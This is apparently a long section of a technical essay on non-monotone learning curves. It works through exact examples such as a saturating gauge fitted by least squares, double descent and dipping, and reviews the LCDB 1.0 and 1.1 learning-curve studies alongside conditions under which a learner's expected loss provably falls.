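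*Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (Hanneke, 2015) proves error bounds for a more general procedure, called a consistent monotone rule. Such a rule assigns each sample a region that contains none of the sample's points and never grows when a point is added to the sample. For a learner, the region is the set of inputs on which its hypothesis is wrong. If the possible regions have VC dimension d, the expected risk after n examples is at most 68(d + 1)/n. For the Closure algorithm, the hypothesis can be reconstructed from at most d of the examples, which improves the bound to (21d + 34)/n.

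The general bound for ERMs in realizable problems is roughly d ln(n/d)/n. When the error regions are nested, this improves to a constant times d/n. The proof splits the sample in half. Let q be the probability of the error region after the first half. About qn/2 of the remaining examples fall inside that region, and the final error region must lie within it and avoid all of them. Applying the general bound to these examples shows that the final region is at most a fraction of about d ln(qn/2d)/(qn/2) of the earlier one. Multiplying by q bounds the final region's probability by about 2d ln(qn/2d)/n. By the same argument at earlier stages, q is at most a constant times d/n, so the logarithm is at most a constant too.

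This proof derives the bound from the shrinking region. Li and colleagues reason in the opposite direction, inferring from the bound that the loss falls.

The choice of hypothesis also affects how fast an ERM learns. *A New PAC Bound for Intersection-Closed Concept Classes*, by Auer and Ortner, shows that on some classes, other learners that fit every training example need an extra factor of ln(1/ε) in the number of examples, while the Closure algorithm does not.

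### The exact error of the cut-off learner

For the cut-off learner, we can calculate how far the bound is from the truth. Take n + 1 tests, leave one out at random, and let the upper-end rule learn from the other n. Its probability of error on the test left out is its expected risk. The rule is wrong only if that component failed at a lower temperature than every other failure. Exactly one of the n + 1 components fits this description, unless all of them worked. For uniform temperatures on [0, 1] and a true cut-off at a, all of them work with probability aⁿ⁺¹, so the earlier formula for a cut-off at 0.5 generalises to

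(1 − aⁿ⁺¹)/(n + 1).

The VC bound of Li and colleagues for the same problem is 8en exp(−nε²/32). It excludes nothing at any error level until there are about 280 tests, so it is vacuous at their first sample size, 200. At an error of 0.1, it excludes nothing until there are about 44,000 tests. The table gives exact values for a = 0.5.

| Tests | Exact expected risk | Hanneke's limit on expected risk | Error at which the bound distribution starts |
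|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.0050 | 0.275 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.055 | 0.565 |
| 10,000 | 0.00010 | 0.0055 | 0.198 |
| 44,000 | 0.000023 | 0.00125 | 0.100 |

At the largest sample in the experiment, the bound distribution starts at an error nearly 2,000 times the true average, so the two distributions are far from merging. The starting error of the bound distribution would take about six million tests to drop below 0.01. For the iris dataset, the formula gives a starting excess risk of 0.39 at 10,000 examples.

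Much of the gap comes from using an agnostic bound on a realizable problem. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, the agnostic bound needs about 54,300 tests, compared with 37 for the bound designed for cut-offs. Li and colleagues remark that a systematic account of tight bounds for realizable VC classes is still an open problem, but Hanneke had already determined, up to constant factors, how many examples the best learner needs in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015). A general bound for ERMs on realizable problems, dating back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1974, would also have been much tighter here. In the form Hanneke uses, it limits the error after 10,000 tests to 0.0042 with 95% confidence, compared with 0.22 for the agnostic bound.

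The rest of the gap comes from the proof technique. Bottou (2014) points to the union bound, which could be reasonably accurate if the bad events were independent and improbable, but nothing guarantees that they are. He adds that bounds based on how few examples determine the hypothesis are often much more realistic. The leave-one-out calculation above is of that kind, because a single test determines the cut-off, and it gives the exact answer here.

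The gap between VC bounds and measured errors can vary with the type of input. In *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?*, Cohn and Tesauro trained networks with 50 inputs and no hidden units on two versions of one task. In the first, the inputs were 0 or 1 and the network had to detect a majority of 1s. In the second, the inputs were real numbers between 0 and 1 and the network had to detect whether their sum was above 25. They trained 20 networks at each sample size from 40 to 500. The error fell exponentially on the binary task. On the real-valued task, it fell roughly like 1/n and stayed within a constant factor of the theoretical bounds. The networks had the same VC dimension in both cases, so the bound could not have determined the shape of the curve.

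### Varying the tie-breaking rule

The experiments support the claim that the bound is conservative, and the exact calculations show by how much. The experiments cannot test whether PAC learnability alone makes the loss fall as the sample grows, because each problem had only one learner, and in two of the problems a shrinking region of error already explains the fall. A proper test would fix the class and the distribution, which also fixes the bound, and change only how the ERM chooses among hypotheses that fit the training data equally well.

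The sample sizes would have to change too. Suppose an ERM for cut-offs uses the midpoint rule when the number of tests is odd and the upper-end rule when it is even. With a = 0.5, its expected risk nearly doubles from 0.0025 after 199 tests to 0.0050 after 200, and does so again at every later even number. But Li and colleagues measured only at multiples of 200, which are all even, so this learner would have produced the same curve in their experiment as the upper-end rule.

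Measuring the risk only every 25 tests can also hide rises. When a learner chooses between the two constant rules and breaks ties in favour of "always fails", its expected risk rises at every even test. But measured every 25 tests, the risk falls from 0.431 at 25 to 0.420 at 50 and 0.405 at 100, and it keeps falling at every later step, so these measurements would show no rises at all.

A better experiment could use the conjunctions with four ERMs: the Closure algorithm, one that returns the shortest rule that fits, one that picks at random among the rules that fit, and one that takes the first fitting rule from a fixed list. Each run should extend its sample one example at a time instead of drawing a new sample at each size. For the two constant rules, the hundredth test raises the expected risk by about 0.001. With 1,000 fresh samples at each size, the standard error of the difference is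 0.0014, too large to detect the rise reliably. Extending the same 1,000 samples reduces it to about 0.0005. With only three or four measurements, a computer could enumerate the possible samples and avoid the noise.

A second round of experiments should include some wrong labels. If the test rig records a failing component as working, the Closure learner may delete a true requirement, which can enlarge its region of error. The learner may then no longer be an ERM, so the experiment would need learners that minimise the number of mistakes on the sample.

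The hand-calculated examples already prove that the loss can rise with more data even when a problem is learnable. The experiment would show how often these rises occur, and how large they are, under tie-breaking rules that people might use.

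## Empirical risk minimisers whose expected loss rises

In the finite classes above, the loss rose because of how the learner broke ties or ordered its hypotheses. The expected loss can also rise in least-squares regression, where a single slope fits the sample best and the learner has no choice to make. Viering and colleagues gave two examples of non-monotone empirical risk minimisers when they posed the open problem in 2019, and Loog and colleagues proved general theorems later that year.

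Their theorems cover linear models that minimise the squared, absolute or hinge loss on the sample and are evaluated with the same loss on new data. (The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, is max(0, 1 − yŷ) for a label y of 1 or −1 and a prediction ŷ.) None of these learners is even weakly monotonic, and neither is maximum likelihood estimation of a normal distribution's variance. For each of them, and for any sample size, there is a distribution on which the expected loss rises at some later point as data is added.

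### One rare example and one common one

The proofs rely on a lemma about distributions with only two possible examples, a common one, b, and a rare one, a, which has a tiny probability q. A sample of n examples then almost always contains only copies of b. With probability about nq, it contains exactly one copy of a, and samples with two or more copies are rare enough to ignore.

If the sample contains only b, the learner returns the same hypothesis for every n. Call its loss on the two examples L(a) and L(b). If the sample contains a once, the learner compromises between a and the n − 1 copies of b, and its loss on b goes up by some amount D(n). Averaging over both cases and dropping terms in q² gives

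expected risk ≈ L(b) + q[ L(a) − L(b) + nD(n) ].

Only nD(n) depends on the sample size. The factor n is there because a larger sample is more likely to contain a, and D(n) is the damage that a does when it appears. The expected risk therefore rises from n to n + 1, for every small enough q, if

(n + 1)D(n + 1) > nD(n).

To prevent a rise at n = 10, the eleventh example would have to reduce the damage by at least 1/11. At n = 100, the required reduction is 1/101. If the damage shrinks by less, the expected loss rises. This holds despite the approximation, because for a fixed n the exact change in risk is a polynomial in q, and its lowest-order term determines its sign when q is small enough.

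### A gauge that saturates

Suppose the engineer calibrates a gauge by fitting a line through the origin, y = βx, to loads x and readings y. The gauge saturates at a reading of 1. Nearly all loads are 0.1, just enough to saturate it, and give the data point b = (0.1, 1). A small share q of loads are 1 and also produce a reading of 1, giving the data point a = (1, 1).

The least-squares slope is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x². From small loads alone, it is 10. That slope is exactly right for small loads but predicts a reading of 10 for a large one, a squared error of 81. If the sample contains one large load, the slope becomes

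(1 + 0.1(n − 1)) / (1 + 0.01(n − 1)).

With ten examples that is 1.74, so the line predicts a reading of 0.17 for a small load instead of 1. In general the loss on small loads is 0.81/(1 + 0.01(n − 1))², and the lemma gives

expected risk ≈ q[ 81 + 0.81n/(1 + 0.01(n − 1))² ].

This climbs from about 81.8q after one example to 101.5q after 99, and then falls.

The expected loss rises because least squares weights each example by x², so one large load has as much weight as 100 small ones. In a sample of 20 or 30, adding a few more examples makes a large load more likely to appear but barely dilutes its effect if it does. The damage starts to shrink faster than its probability grows only when the small loads together begin to match the weight of the large one. A single large load in a sample of 50 is also heavily over-represented, because it makes up 2% of the sample, while large loads make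 up perhaps 0.1% of all loads.

For q = 0.001, we can add up all the possible samples and get the exact curve.

| Examples | Chance that the sample contains a large load | Loss on small loads if it contains one | Exact expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.810 | 0.0817 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.682 | 0.0870 |
| 40 | 3.9% | 0.419 | 0.0946 |
| 70 | 6.8% | 0.284 | 0.0960 |
| 200 | 18.1% | 0.091 | 0.0910 |
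| 600 | 45.1% | 0.017 | 0.0821 |

The expected loss peaks at about 70 examples instead of 99 because the approximation ignores the information that a large load gives the learner about large loads. After 600 examples, the expected loss is still slightly above its value after one. The best possible slope has a loss of 0.0736, so the excess risk almost triples between the first example and the seventieth.

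Chen, Loog and Krijthe (2023), in *Explaining Two Strange Learning Curves*, split the expected loss on this problem into squared bias, the loss of the average prediction, and variance, the part due to differences between samples. Over the first 40 examples the squared bias falls from 0.081 to 0.077, but the variance grows from 0.001 to 0.017. Variance usually falls with more data. It rises here because a single example gives the same wrong slope, 10, in 999 runs out of 1,000, whereas by 40 examples one run in 25 contains a large load and produces a very different slope.

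Smaller common loads move the peak to larger samples. If the common load is s instead of 0.1, the approximate curve rises until n = 1/s² − 1, which is 9,999 for s = 0.01. The peak stays about a quarter higher than the start of the curve. The absolute rise need not shrink either. With s = 0.01 and q = 0.00001, the expected loss rises from 0.098 to about 0.116 at around 7,000 examples. As long as the domain contains inputs arbitrarily close to zero, the loss can still rise after any sample size N, which is the squared-loss part of the theorem.

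### The same lemma for other losses

With the absolute loss, the damage does not shrink at first. Suppose the sample has one large load and n − 1 small ones. As the slope rises from 1 to 10, the error on the large load grows at rate 1, and the total error on the small loads falls at rate 0.1(n − 1). The learner therefore keeps the slope at 1 while n is at most 10, and its loss on small loads stays at 0.9. Over this range, nD(n) grows in proportion to n. With a common load of s, this continues until n is about 1/s.

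The hinge loss behaves the same way if the rare example has the opposite label, a = (1, −1). The learner then chooses between slopes of −1 and 10, and the damage is 1.1 until the small loads outweigh the large one.

Suppose we fit a normal distribution with known mean 0 and unknown variance. The loss is the negative log-likelihood, which is large when the fitted distribution gives new data a low density. The maximum likelihood estimate of the variance is the average of the squared observations. Let the common observation be 0.1 and the rare one 1. One rare observation among ten raises the estimate from 0.01 to 0.109, which makes the fitted distribution far too wide for the common value. By the lemma, the expected loss rises until about 46 observations, and a smaller common value can again delay the peak arbitrarily long.

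### A jagged curve for the absolute loss

The lemma requires q to be small. One of the exact curves that Loog and colleagues calculated is for the absolute loss with the same two loads, but with large loads making up 10% of the total. This curve rises and falls repeatedly.

Chen and colleagues explain the pattern by showing that only two slopes are possible. A slope of 1 is right for large loads and has an expected loss of 0.81. A slope of 10 is right for small loads and has an expected loss of 0.90. The learner picks the slope with more total weight in the sample, where a large load counts ten times as much as a small one. This is similar to the earlier example of two constant rules, except that the data points have unequal weights.

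In a sample of up to 11 loads, one large load is enough for the learner to choose the better slope. In a sample of 12, the 11 small loads outweigh a single large one, so the learner needs at least two large loads.

| Examples | Chance of the worse slope | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.891 |
| 11 | 0.314 | 0.838 |
| 12 | 0.659 | 0.869 |
| 22 | 0.339 | 0.841 |
| 23 | 0.592 | 0.863 |
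| 33 | 0.346 | 0.841 |
| 34 | 0.554 | 0.860 |

The loss jumps again after every further 11 examples, and Chen and colleagues prove that this never stops. At each jump, one more kind of sample starts to give the worse slope. The other kinds become slightly less likely, but that reduction is always less than an eleventh of the increase. The learner needs 165 examples to reach a lower expected loss than it had after 11. The jump at 1,002 examples still adds about 0.002 to the loss.

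The tie-breaking rule hardly matters. The two slopes tie only if the sample has exactly ten small loads for each large one, and breaking ties the other way would only move each jump one example earlier.

If large loads make up only 5% of the total, the slope of 10 becomes the better one, and the pattern reverses. The expected loss rises with each added example, from 0.470 after one to 0.625 after 11, then drops to 0.498 after the twelfth.

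### Regularisation and intercepts

Regularisation is the usual remedy for a model that reacts too strongly to a few examples. Ridge regression adds a penalty λβ² to the sum of squared errors, which pulls the slope towards zero. Chen and colleagues tried it on the saturating gauge with q = 0.001 and found that the loss fell steadily over the first 40 examples unless λ was small.

The improvement is partly due to a higher starting loss. With λ = 0.1, the expected loss falls from 0.826 after one example to 0.103 after 40, but stays above the unregularised loss throughout that range. By 60 examples it is slightly lower. With λ = 0.05, the expected loss falls below the unregularised loss sooner, but later rises from 0.0890 after 40 examples to 0.0902 after 70.

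Regularisation can also create a rise where there was none, as another of the exact curves by Loog and colleagues shows. A simple case is a load that is always 1, with readings that have mean μ and variance σ². Least squares then returns the average reading, whose excess risk is σ²/n and falls with every example. With the ridge penalty, the excess risk is

(λ²μ² + nσ²)/(n + λ)².

If μ = 0, the expected excess loss rises until n = λ. For λ = 10 and σ = 1, it grows from 0.008 after one example to 0.025 after ten, and returns to 0.008 only after 100. With no data, the penalty sets the estimate to 0, which is the correct value here, and noise in the first examples then moves it away.

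Loog and Viering describe the same effect for a Bayesian learner that predicts a fair coin. It starts from a uniform prior, so before any flip it gives heads a probability of ½, which is the best possible prediction. After one flip it gives heads ⅓ or ⅔. Its expected log loss rises from 0.693 before any flip to 0.752 after one and 0.765 after two, then falls back towards 0.693. A starting prediction that happens to be optimal can produce such a rise in almost any Bayesian estimation problem.

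The missing intercept in the gauge example might also look suspicious. With an intercept, the learner could fit both loads perfectly with the flat line y = 1, so two points no longer suffice. But Loog and colleagues also plot an exact curve for a model with an intercept, and a third point is enough to restore the mechanism. Suppose half the common examples are (0, 0), the other half are (0.1, 1), and the rare one is (1, 1). If each sample contains the two common examples in equal numbers, the same calculation gives an expected risk of about

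q[ 81 + 29,322n/(n + 361)² ].

This climbs from about 90q at 50 examples to 101q at 361. With an intercept, the common loads constrain the slope only through the small distance between them, so the peak comes later than it does without one.

### Does the distribution have to change with n?

In the theorems, the bad distribution can depend on the sample size. For the gauge with q = 0.001, the squared loss rises once and then falls. We had to change the loads to get a rise at 7,000 examples. Someone who collects data from one fixed source might therefore accept the theorems and still expect the loss to fall eventually.

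These examples are compatible with that hope for the squared loss and the normal variance, but not for the absolute loss, where the jagged curve comes from one fixed distribution and keeps rising at intervals indefinitely. The hope is also of limited use, because the engineer can't tell when the rise is over without knowing how rare and how influential the unusual loads are. Anyone who infers monotonicity from PAC learnability should also expect it to be guaranteed for every distribution, as the PAC guarantee is.

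A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Loog and colleagues found the definition of monotonicity rather strict and asked whether the proofs would hold if the risk only had to converge. They would not, because the expected loss in both gauge examples converges to the lowest loss that any slope can reach, even though it sometimes rises as data is added.

These learning curves also differ from two better-known kinds in which performance worsens with more data. Loog and Viering rule out peaking, where the loss rises near the point at which the sample size matches the model's capacity, because a model with one parameter can get worse at any sample size. They rule out dipping, where performance deteriorates permanently, because the learner minimises the same loss used to evaluate it and its performance recovers.

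### Models that do not fit the data

Perhaps the loss rises in these examples because the models are wrong. No straight line through the origin describes a saturating gauge, and observations that are always 0.1 or 1 are not normal with mean 0. Chen and colleagues give this view some support. They show that if y = βx plus mean-zero noise independent of x, the least-squares slope is right on average and its variance falls with every example. Sellke and Yin proved that the variance estimate is monotone when the data are normal.

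But expected loss can rise with more data even when the model can represent the average output exactly. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) constructs a problem with two kinds of input and a separate coefficient for each. With probability 0.98 the input is of the first kind and the output is exactly 1. Otherwise the input is of the second kind and the output is 20 or −20 with equal probability, so its average is 0. A linear model can represent both averages exactly.

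In this problem, the expected loss of ridge regression rises from below 8.157 after one example to above 8.179 after two, even with the best possible λ for each sample size. Noise contributes 8 to the loss in both cases, so the excess risk grows by about 14%. A second example roughly doubles the chance of drawing a noisy output, and the learner fits that noise. The same penalty applies to both coefficients, so a penalty strong enough to suppress the noise would distort the coefficient that the clean examples determine. The problem violates only the condition that the noise not depend on the input.

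So misspecification explains the rises in the gauge example, and a model that is right about both the average and the noise can avoid them. PAC learnability still does not imply that expected loss never rises with more data, because agnostic guarantees also cover misspecified models.

### Losses other than the 0–1 loss

Classical PAC theory concerns the 0–1 loss, whereas these theorems concern unbounded losses. If slopes and readings are unbounded, no sample size guarantees a small excess squared loss under every distribution, so the gauge might seem to fall outside PAC theory.

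If loads, readings and slopes are restricted to values between 0 and 1, the squared loss never exceeds 1 and the class is learnable in the agnostic sense. The example fits these limits if the common example becomes (s, s) and the rare one (1, s). This change multiplies every reading and slope by s, and every loss by s². The slopes then lie between s and 1, and the learning curve keeps its shape. Least squares therefore fails to be weakly monotonic even in a learnable problem with a bounded loss.

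The restriction limits the size of the rises, as any PAC bound must. For s = 0.01, the increase of 0.018 at around 7,000 examples becomes 0.0000018.

The theorems do not cover the 0–1 loss, for which a better tie-breaking rule might still make an empirical risk minimiser monotone. Tie-breaking cannot help with the squared loss, because the sample determines the slope in every one of these gauge problems. The class of lines through the origin therefore has no monotone empirical risk minimiser under the squared loss.

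## How often measured learning curves rise, and why

The earlier examples used distributions that researchers chose to make the loss rise. Learning curves measured on real data also rise, often in one of two patterns, though the saturating gauge fits neither. In peaking, the error rises as the number of examples approaches the number of model parameters, then falls. In dipping, the error is lowest at some finite sample size and stays higher for all larger samples.

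### Peaking

*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces peaking to 1989, when F. Vallet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on artificial data by least squares. Manfred Opper and colleagues gave the first theoretical account a year later. In 1995, Robert Duin proposed a procedure that removes the peak by selecting which examples to train on and discarding the rest. Marina Skurichina and Duin later found that adding random inputs, which carry no information, could also reduce a classifier's error at the peak. Both remedies work by increasing the difference between the number of examples and the number of parameters.

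Interest in peaking revived around 2019, when Mikhail Belkin and colleagues plotted error against the number of parameters for a fixed sample. Error fell on both sides of a peak, a pattern they named "double descent". Peaking in a learning curve is the same effect with the model fixed and the sample growing, so many authors now call it sample-wise double descent.

The simplest case can be solved exactly. Suppose each input has d = 20 independent, normally distributed measurements with mean 0 and variance 1. The output is a weighted sum of them plus noise of variance 1, and the squared true weights sum to 1. The learner uses least squares. With fewer than 20 examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit the sample perfectly, and the learner takes the one with the smallest sum of squares. Nakkiran (2019) points out in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* that gradient descent starting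 from zero reaches the same solution.

The excess risk here is the squared distance between the learned weights and the true ones. A theorem by Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, gives its average when the model uses every input:

(1 − n/d) + n/(d − n − 1) for n up to d − 2,

d/(n − d − 1) for n from d + 2 upwards.

| Examples | Signal not yet learned | Noise fitted | Expected excess risk |
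|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.11 | 1.61 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 4.00 |
| 18 | 0.10 | 18.00 | 18.10 |
| 19 to 21 | – | infinite | infinite |
| 22 | 0 | 20.00 | 20.00 |
| 30 | 0 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| 40 | 0 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first term falls with every example because the learned weights must lie in the span of the n inputs. On average, n random directions out of d capture a share n/d of the true weights.

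The second term causes the peak. To fit the noise in one example without changing the fit to the others, the learner has to use the part of that input that the other inputs don't cover. With ten examples, this part has 11 dimensions, and a small change in the weights is enough. With 18 examples it has three dimensions, and with 20 it has only one. The smaller this part is, the larger the weights needed to fit the noise. The average error is infinite from 19 to 21 examples because this part is occasionally close to zero, although the error in any single run is finite.

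Past 21 examples, least squares can no longer fit all the noise and begins to average it out, so the loss falls with every further example. But it still needs 42 examples to beat a rule that ignores the data and always predicts zero, which has an excess risk of 1.

With less noise, the curve falls before it rises. Nakkiran plots a case with 1,000 inputs and a noise variance of 0.01, which multiplies the noise terms in both formulas by 0.01. The excess risk drops to about 0.19 at 899 examples, rises sharply around 1,000, and is back below 0.19 at 1,054.

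No tie-breaking rule can remove this peak, because with 20 examples only one set of weights fits the data exactly. Every ERM returns those weights and has an infinite expected loss. Misspecification does not cause the peak either, because the model correctly describes both the signal and the noise.

PAC theory does not rule out the peak. The squared error on these data has no upper limit, so the classical bounds do not apply to it. They do apply to classifiers with a flat boundary in 20 dimensions, which have VC dimension 21, but the bound that Li and colleagues use rules nothing out until there are about 4,840 examples. A sharper bound would still be weak near the peak if it had to hold for every ERM. For example, if the class can label 21 equally likely points in every possible way, a sample of 21 misses 36% of them on average, and an ERM may get all of those wrong.

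Support vector machines (SVMs) and a close relative seem to avoid peaking. Their curves fell steadily in Duin's experiments and in several theoretical analyses. On some other problems, the curve has more than one peak. *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (2026) attributes extra peaks in regression to the positions of zeros in the table of inputs, and gives an example in which data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training examples) produces them. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), theorists can now derive the whole curve for linear regression and a few related models, but still lack a complete theory for neural networks.

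### Dipping

Loog and Duin described dipping in 2012. It can occur with only two different loads. Suppose 80% of components carry a load of 0.01 and hold (label 1), while 20% carry a load of 1 and break (label −1). The engineer fits y = βx by least squares and predicts "holds" whenever βx is positive. Since every load is positive, the learner in effect chooses between always predicting "holds", which is wrong 20% of the time, and always predicting "breaks", which is wrong 80% of the time.

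The fitted slope is positive only if small loads outnumber large ones by more than 100 to 1. In a sample of up to 100, this means no large loads at all, which has probability 0.8ⁿ. The expected error rate is therefore

0.8 − 0.6 × 0.8ⁿ,

or 0.32 after one example, 0.42 after two, 0.74 after ten and 0.79 after 20. It never recovers. With unlimited data the learner settles on the worse of its two rules.

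The squared loss, meanwhile, falls from about 1,632 after one example to about 24 after 20. A slope of 100 gives the right prediction for small loads but predicts 100 for a large one, which incurs a very large squared loss. Least squares avoids this loss by fitting a slope close to −1, which predicts the wrong sign for 80% of the components.

Loog and Viering name two conditions for dipping: the model must be misspecified, and the learner must optimise something other than the quantity the curve plots. Most classifiers meet the second condition, because the error rate is hard to minimise directly and they minimise the squared, hinge or logistic loss instead. A suitable substitute loss still leads to the lowest error rate if the class is rich enough to contain the true model. Otherwise, the error rate can be very high. Viering and Loog cite a problem by Shai Ben-David and colleagues on which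 every linear classifier that minimises a convex substitute loss ends up with an error rate close to 1.

None of this contradicts PAC theory, whose guarantee covers learners that minimise the number of mistakes on the sample (empirical risk minimisers, or ERMs). Such a learner would choose "always holds" almost every time once the sample was large, and its error rate would approach 0.2. PAC theory allows temporary peaks but rules out dipping, a permanent deterioration, for an ERM on a learnable class, because the ERM's expected excess risk tends to zero.

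### The learning-curve databases

*LCDB 1.0* (Mohr, Viering and colleagues, 2023), the first large collection of measured learning curves, appeared around 2022. It covers 20 learners trained on up to 246 classification datasets, and concluded that the great majority of curves were mostly well-behaved.

Cheng Yan, Felix Mohr and Tom Viering challenged that conclusion in 2025 with *LCDB 1.1*, which has 28 learners and 265 datasets. They objected mainly that the earlier analysis compared only neighbouring sample sizes, so it could miss a slow rise spread over several steps. The sizes were also far apart, each about 41% larger than the last. For the model with 20 weights, this spacing would include 16, 23 and 32 examples and skip the worst part of the peak. In LCDB 1.1, each size is only about 9% larger than the one before.

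To separate real rises from noise, Yan and colleagues trained every learner 25 times at each sample size, on different splits of the data. They then found the largest increase in average error from any smaller sample size to any larger one, and ran a paired t-test on it. The test compares the two errors split by split, so a split that is hard at both sizes does not distort the result.

Searching all pairs of sample sizes for the largest increase is likely to turn up one by chance, so Yan and colleagues divided the 5% significance level by the number of pairs. A dataset of 1,000 examples leaves up to 810 for training, which gives 46 sample sizes and 1,035 pairs. A rise then counts only if its p-value is below 0.00005. Because curves that miss this strict threshold count as monotone, the reported shares of non-monotone curves are more likely to be too low than too high, though Yan and colleagues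 caution that up to 5% could be false positives in the worst case.

On 72 curated datasets with unscaled inputs, 11.1% of the curves rose significantly. The more widely quoted 14% also includes curves that never rise but violate convexity, meaning that the gains from extra data do not shrink steadily. About 4.4% of curves peaked and 7.1% dipped. The same tests detected rises in 5.1% of the curves in the older database.

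Yan and colleagues say they left out quadratic discriminant analysis, whose results they could not reproduce exactly. But their overall figures match their results for individual learners only if it is included. With it, 184 of the 1,656 curves rise (11.1%), compared with 9.6% without it.

### Which learners are responsible

Rises are much more common for some learners than for others, as this selection shows. The figures are percentages of the 72 datasets, with default settings and unscaled inputs.

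| Learner | Rises | Peaks | Dips |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM with sigmoid kernel | 61.1 | 2.8 | 56.9 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 43.1 | 37.5 | 1.4 |
| Ridge classifier | 18.1 | 13.9 | 4.2 |
| Neural network (multilayer perceptron) | 18.1 | 8.3 | 2.8 |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 18.1 | 2.8 | 19.4 |
| Nearest centroid | 4.2 | 0 | 5.6 |
| Random forest | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Logistic regression | 0 | 0 | 0 |
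| Gradient boosting | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(Some learners have more dips than rises because the test for dipping compares each size only with the last one, and so needs a smaller correction.)

The sigmoid SVM and the two discriminant analyses account for 107 of the 184 rising curves. Among the other 20 learners, 5.3% of curves rise. An engineer who uses gradient boosting or random forests on data like these has little reason to expect a rise, though even the performance of tree ensembles dipped severely on one dataset in the full collection.

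Linear discriminant analysis peaks for the reason already described. It is closely related to least-squares classification, and *LCDB 1.1* confirms that its peaks occur where the number of examples is about equal to the number of inputs. The true share is probably above 37.5%, because the smallest training set has 16 examples, which is too many to show a peak on the around 15% of datasets with fewer than 16 inputs.

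The neural network's peaks were largely an artefact of the software. Training processes the data in batches, and at certain sample sizes the last batch contains only one or a few examples, which disrupts the fit. The peaks therefore appeared at the same sample sizes on different datasets. Rescaling every input to mean 0 and variance 1 removed them and cut the share of rising curves from 18.1% to 2.8%.

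Rescaling the inputs makes rises less common for some learners but not for others. Putting every input on a scale from 0 to 1 nearly eliminated the ridge classifier's rises, but it increased the share of nearest centroid's curves that rise from 4.2% to 18.1%. Linear discriminant analysis gives the same predictions at any scale, so rescaling cannot help it. Yan and colleagues did not tune the learners' settings, such as regularisation strength, although doing so can suppress peaks.

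The dips are harder to explain. Naive Bayes fits a probability model and nearest centroid compares distances to class averages, so neither minimises the error rate. This mismatch of objectives is a plausible cause, but *LCDB 1.1* leaves the causes open. A finite dataset also cannot confirm a dip, because a curve that ends above its minimum might recover with more data.

These results are more relevant to the everyday belief that more data helps than to Li and colleagues' claim about ERMs, because few of the learners minimise the number of mistakes over a class of finite VC dimension. One that does is the "dummy" classifier, a baseline that always predicts the most common class in its sample. With two classes, it chooses between the same two constant rules as the engineer whose components failed regardless of temperature. Its curve rose significantly on 11 of the 72 datasets. This is weak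 evidence, since most of its curves are almost flat and Yan and colleagues excluded it from their analysis, but we would expect a rise from the exact calculation for two constant rules.

### Other tests and larger models

An independent method also singles out linear discriminant analysis. Socol (2023), in *Non-Monotonicity in Empirical Learning Curves*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft, retrained each learner at about 20 training-set sizes near each measured size, fitted a straight line to the errors, and averaged its slope over many splits. A curve counts as non-monotone if the average slope is positive at two consecutive measured sizes. On 3,769 artificial curves, this rule correctly classified 98.8% of the non-monotone ones and 93.9% of the monotone ones. The non-monotone curves were easy to detect because they rose along their whole length. When Socol added a small peak at a single size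 to 590 falling curves, the method detected only 19 of them.

The data page for *Learning Curves Database 1.1* describes a version with several more modern learners, including the boosting method CatBoost and TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data. About 15% of the curves in that version are badly behaved, so adding newer methods did not eliminate the problem. Such curves also make it harder to predict the value of more data. Forecasters usually fit a power law to the first part of a curve, and in *LCDB 1.1* the typical squared error of such a fit was more than ten times as large for non-monotone curves as for monotone ones.

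*Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026) describes a model that helps to show what a rise requires. A learner meets situations at random, masters each one the first time and never forgets it. If situation k has probability pₖ, the chance of meeting an unmastered situation after t trials is the sum of pₖ(1 − pₖ)ᵗ over all situations, which falls with every trial. Novikov notes that the model leaves out generalisation and interference between situations. Least squares has both, since one new example changes its predictions for every input, including those it previously got right.

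The evidence for large neural networks is mixed. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues reported in 2019 that more data can make deep networks worse. But *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that double descent is no longer expected with common practices such as stopping training early, and observes that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with scale. Those studies use far larger training sets than the databases do, and measure the loss at far fewer sizes. Their smooth curves are good evidence for the long-run trend, but would not show a narrow peak between two measured sizes.

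## Conditions under which an unmodified learner is monotone

A wrapper can make any learner monotone, but it wastes data. Some ordinary learners are monotone without one, including the upper-end rule if no test result is wrong. Each proof below assumes something beyond PAC learnability, such as a symmetry among the hypotheses or a correct probability model.

### Averages and fixed cells

The simplest monotone learner estimates a mean by averaging its observations. If each observation has variance σ², the expected excess squared loss is σ²/n, whatever the distribution. Maximum likelihood also averages the observations when it fits a normal distribution with unknown mean and known covariance, and its expected excess log loss in d dimensions is d/(2n). If the assumed covariance is wrong, the constant changes but the excess still falls as 1/n.

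A more general argument shows that the sample average is monotone under any convex (bowl-shaped) loss. The observations 1, 4 and 7 have an average of 4. Leaving out each one in turn gives averages of 5.5, 4 and 2.5, which also average 4. If the true mean is 3, the squared losses of these three leave-one-out estimates average 2.5, while the loss of the full estimate is 1. By Jensen's inequality, a convex loss at the average of several points is at most the average of the losses at those points. With n + 1 observations, each leave-one-out average is an ordinary estimate from n observations, so the expected loss cannot rise from n to n + 1.

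This argument does not apply to the saturating gauge because a least-squares slope is not a plain average. With one large load and nine small ones, the slope is 1.74, but the ten leave-one-out slopes average 2.5 because leaving out the large load gives a slope of 10.

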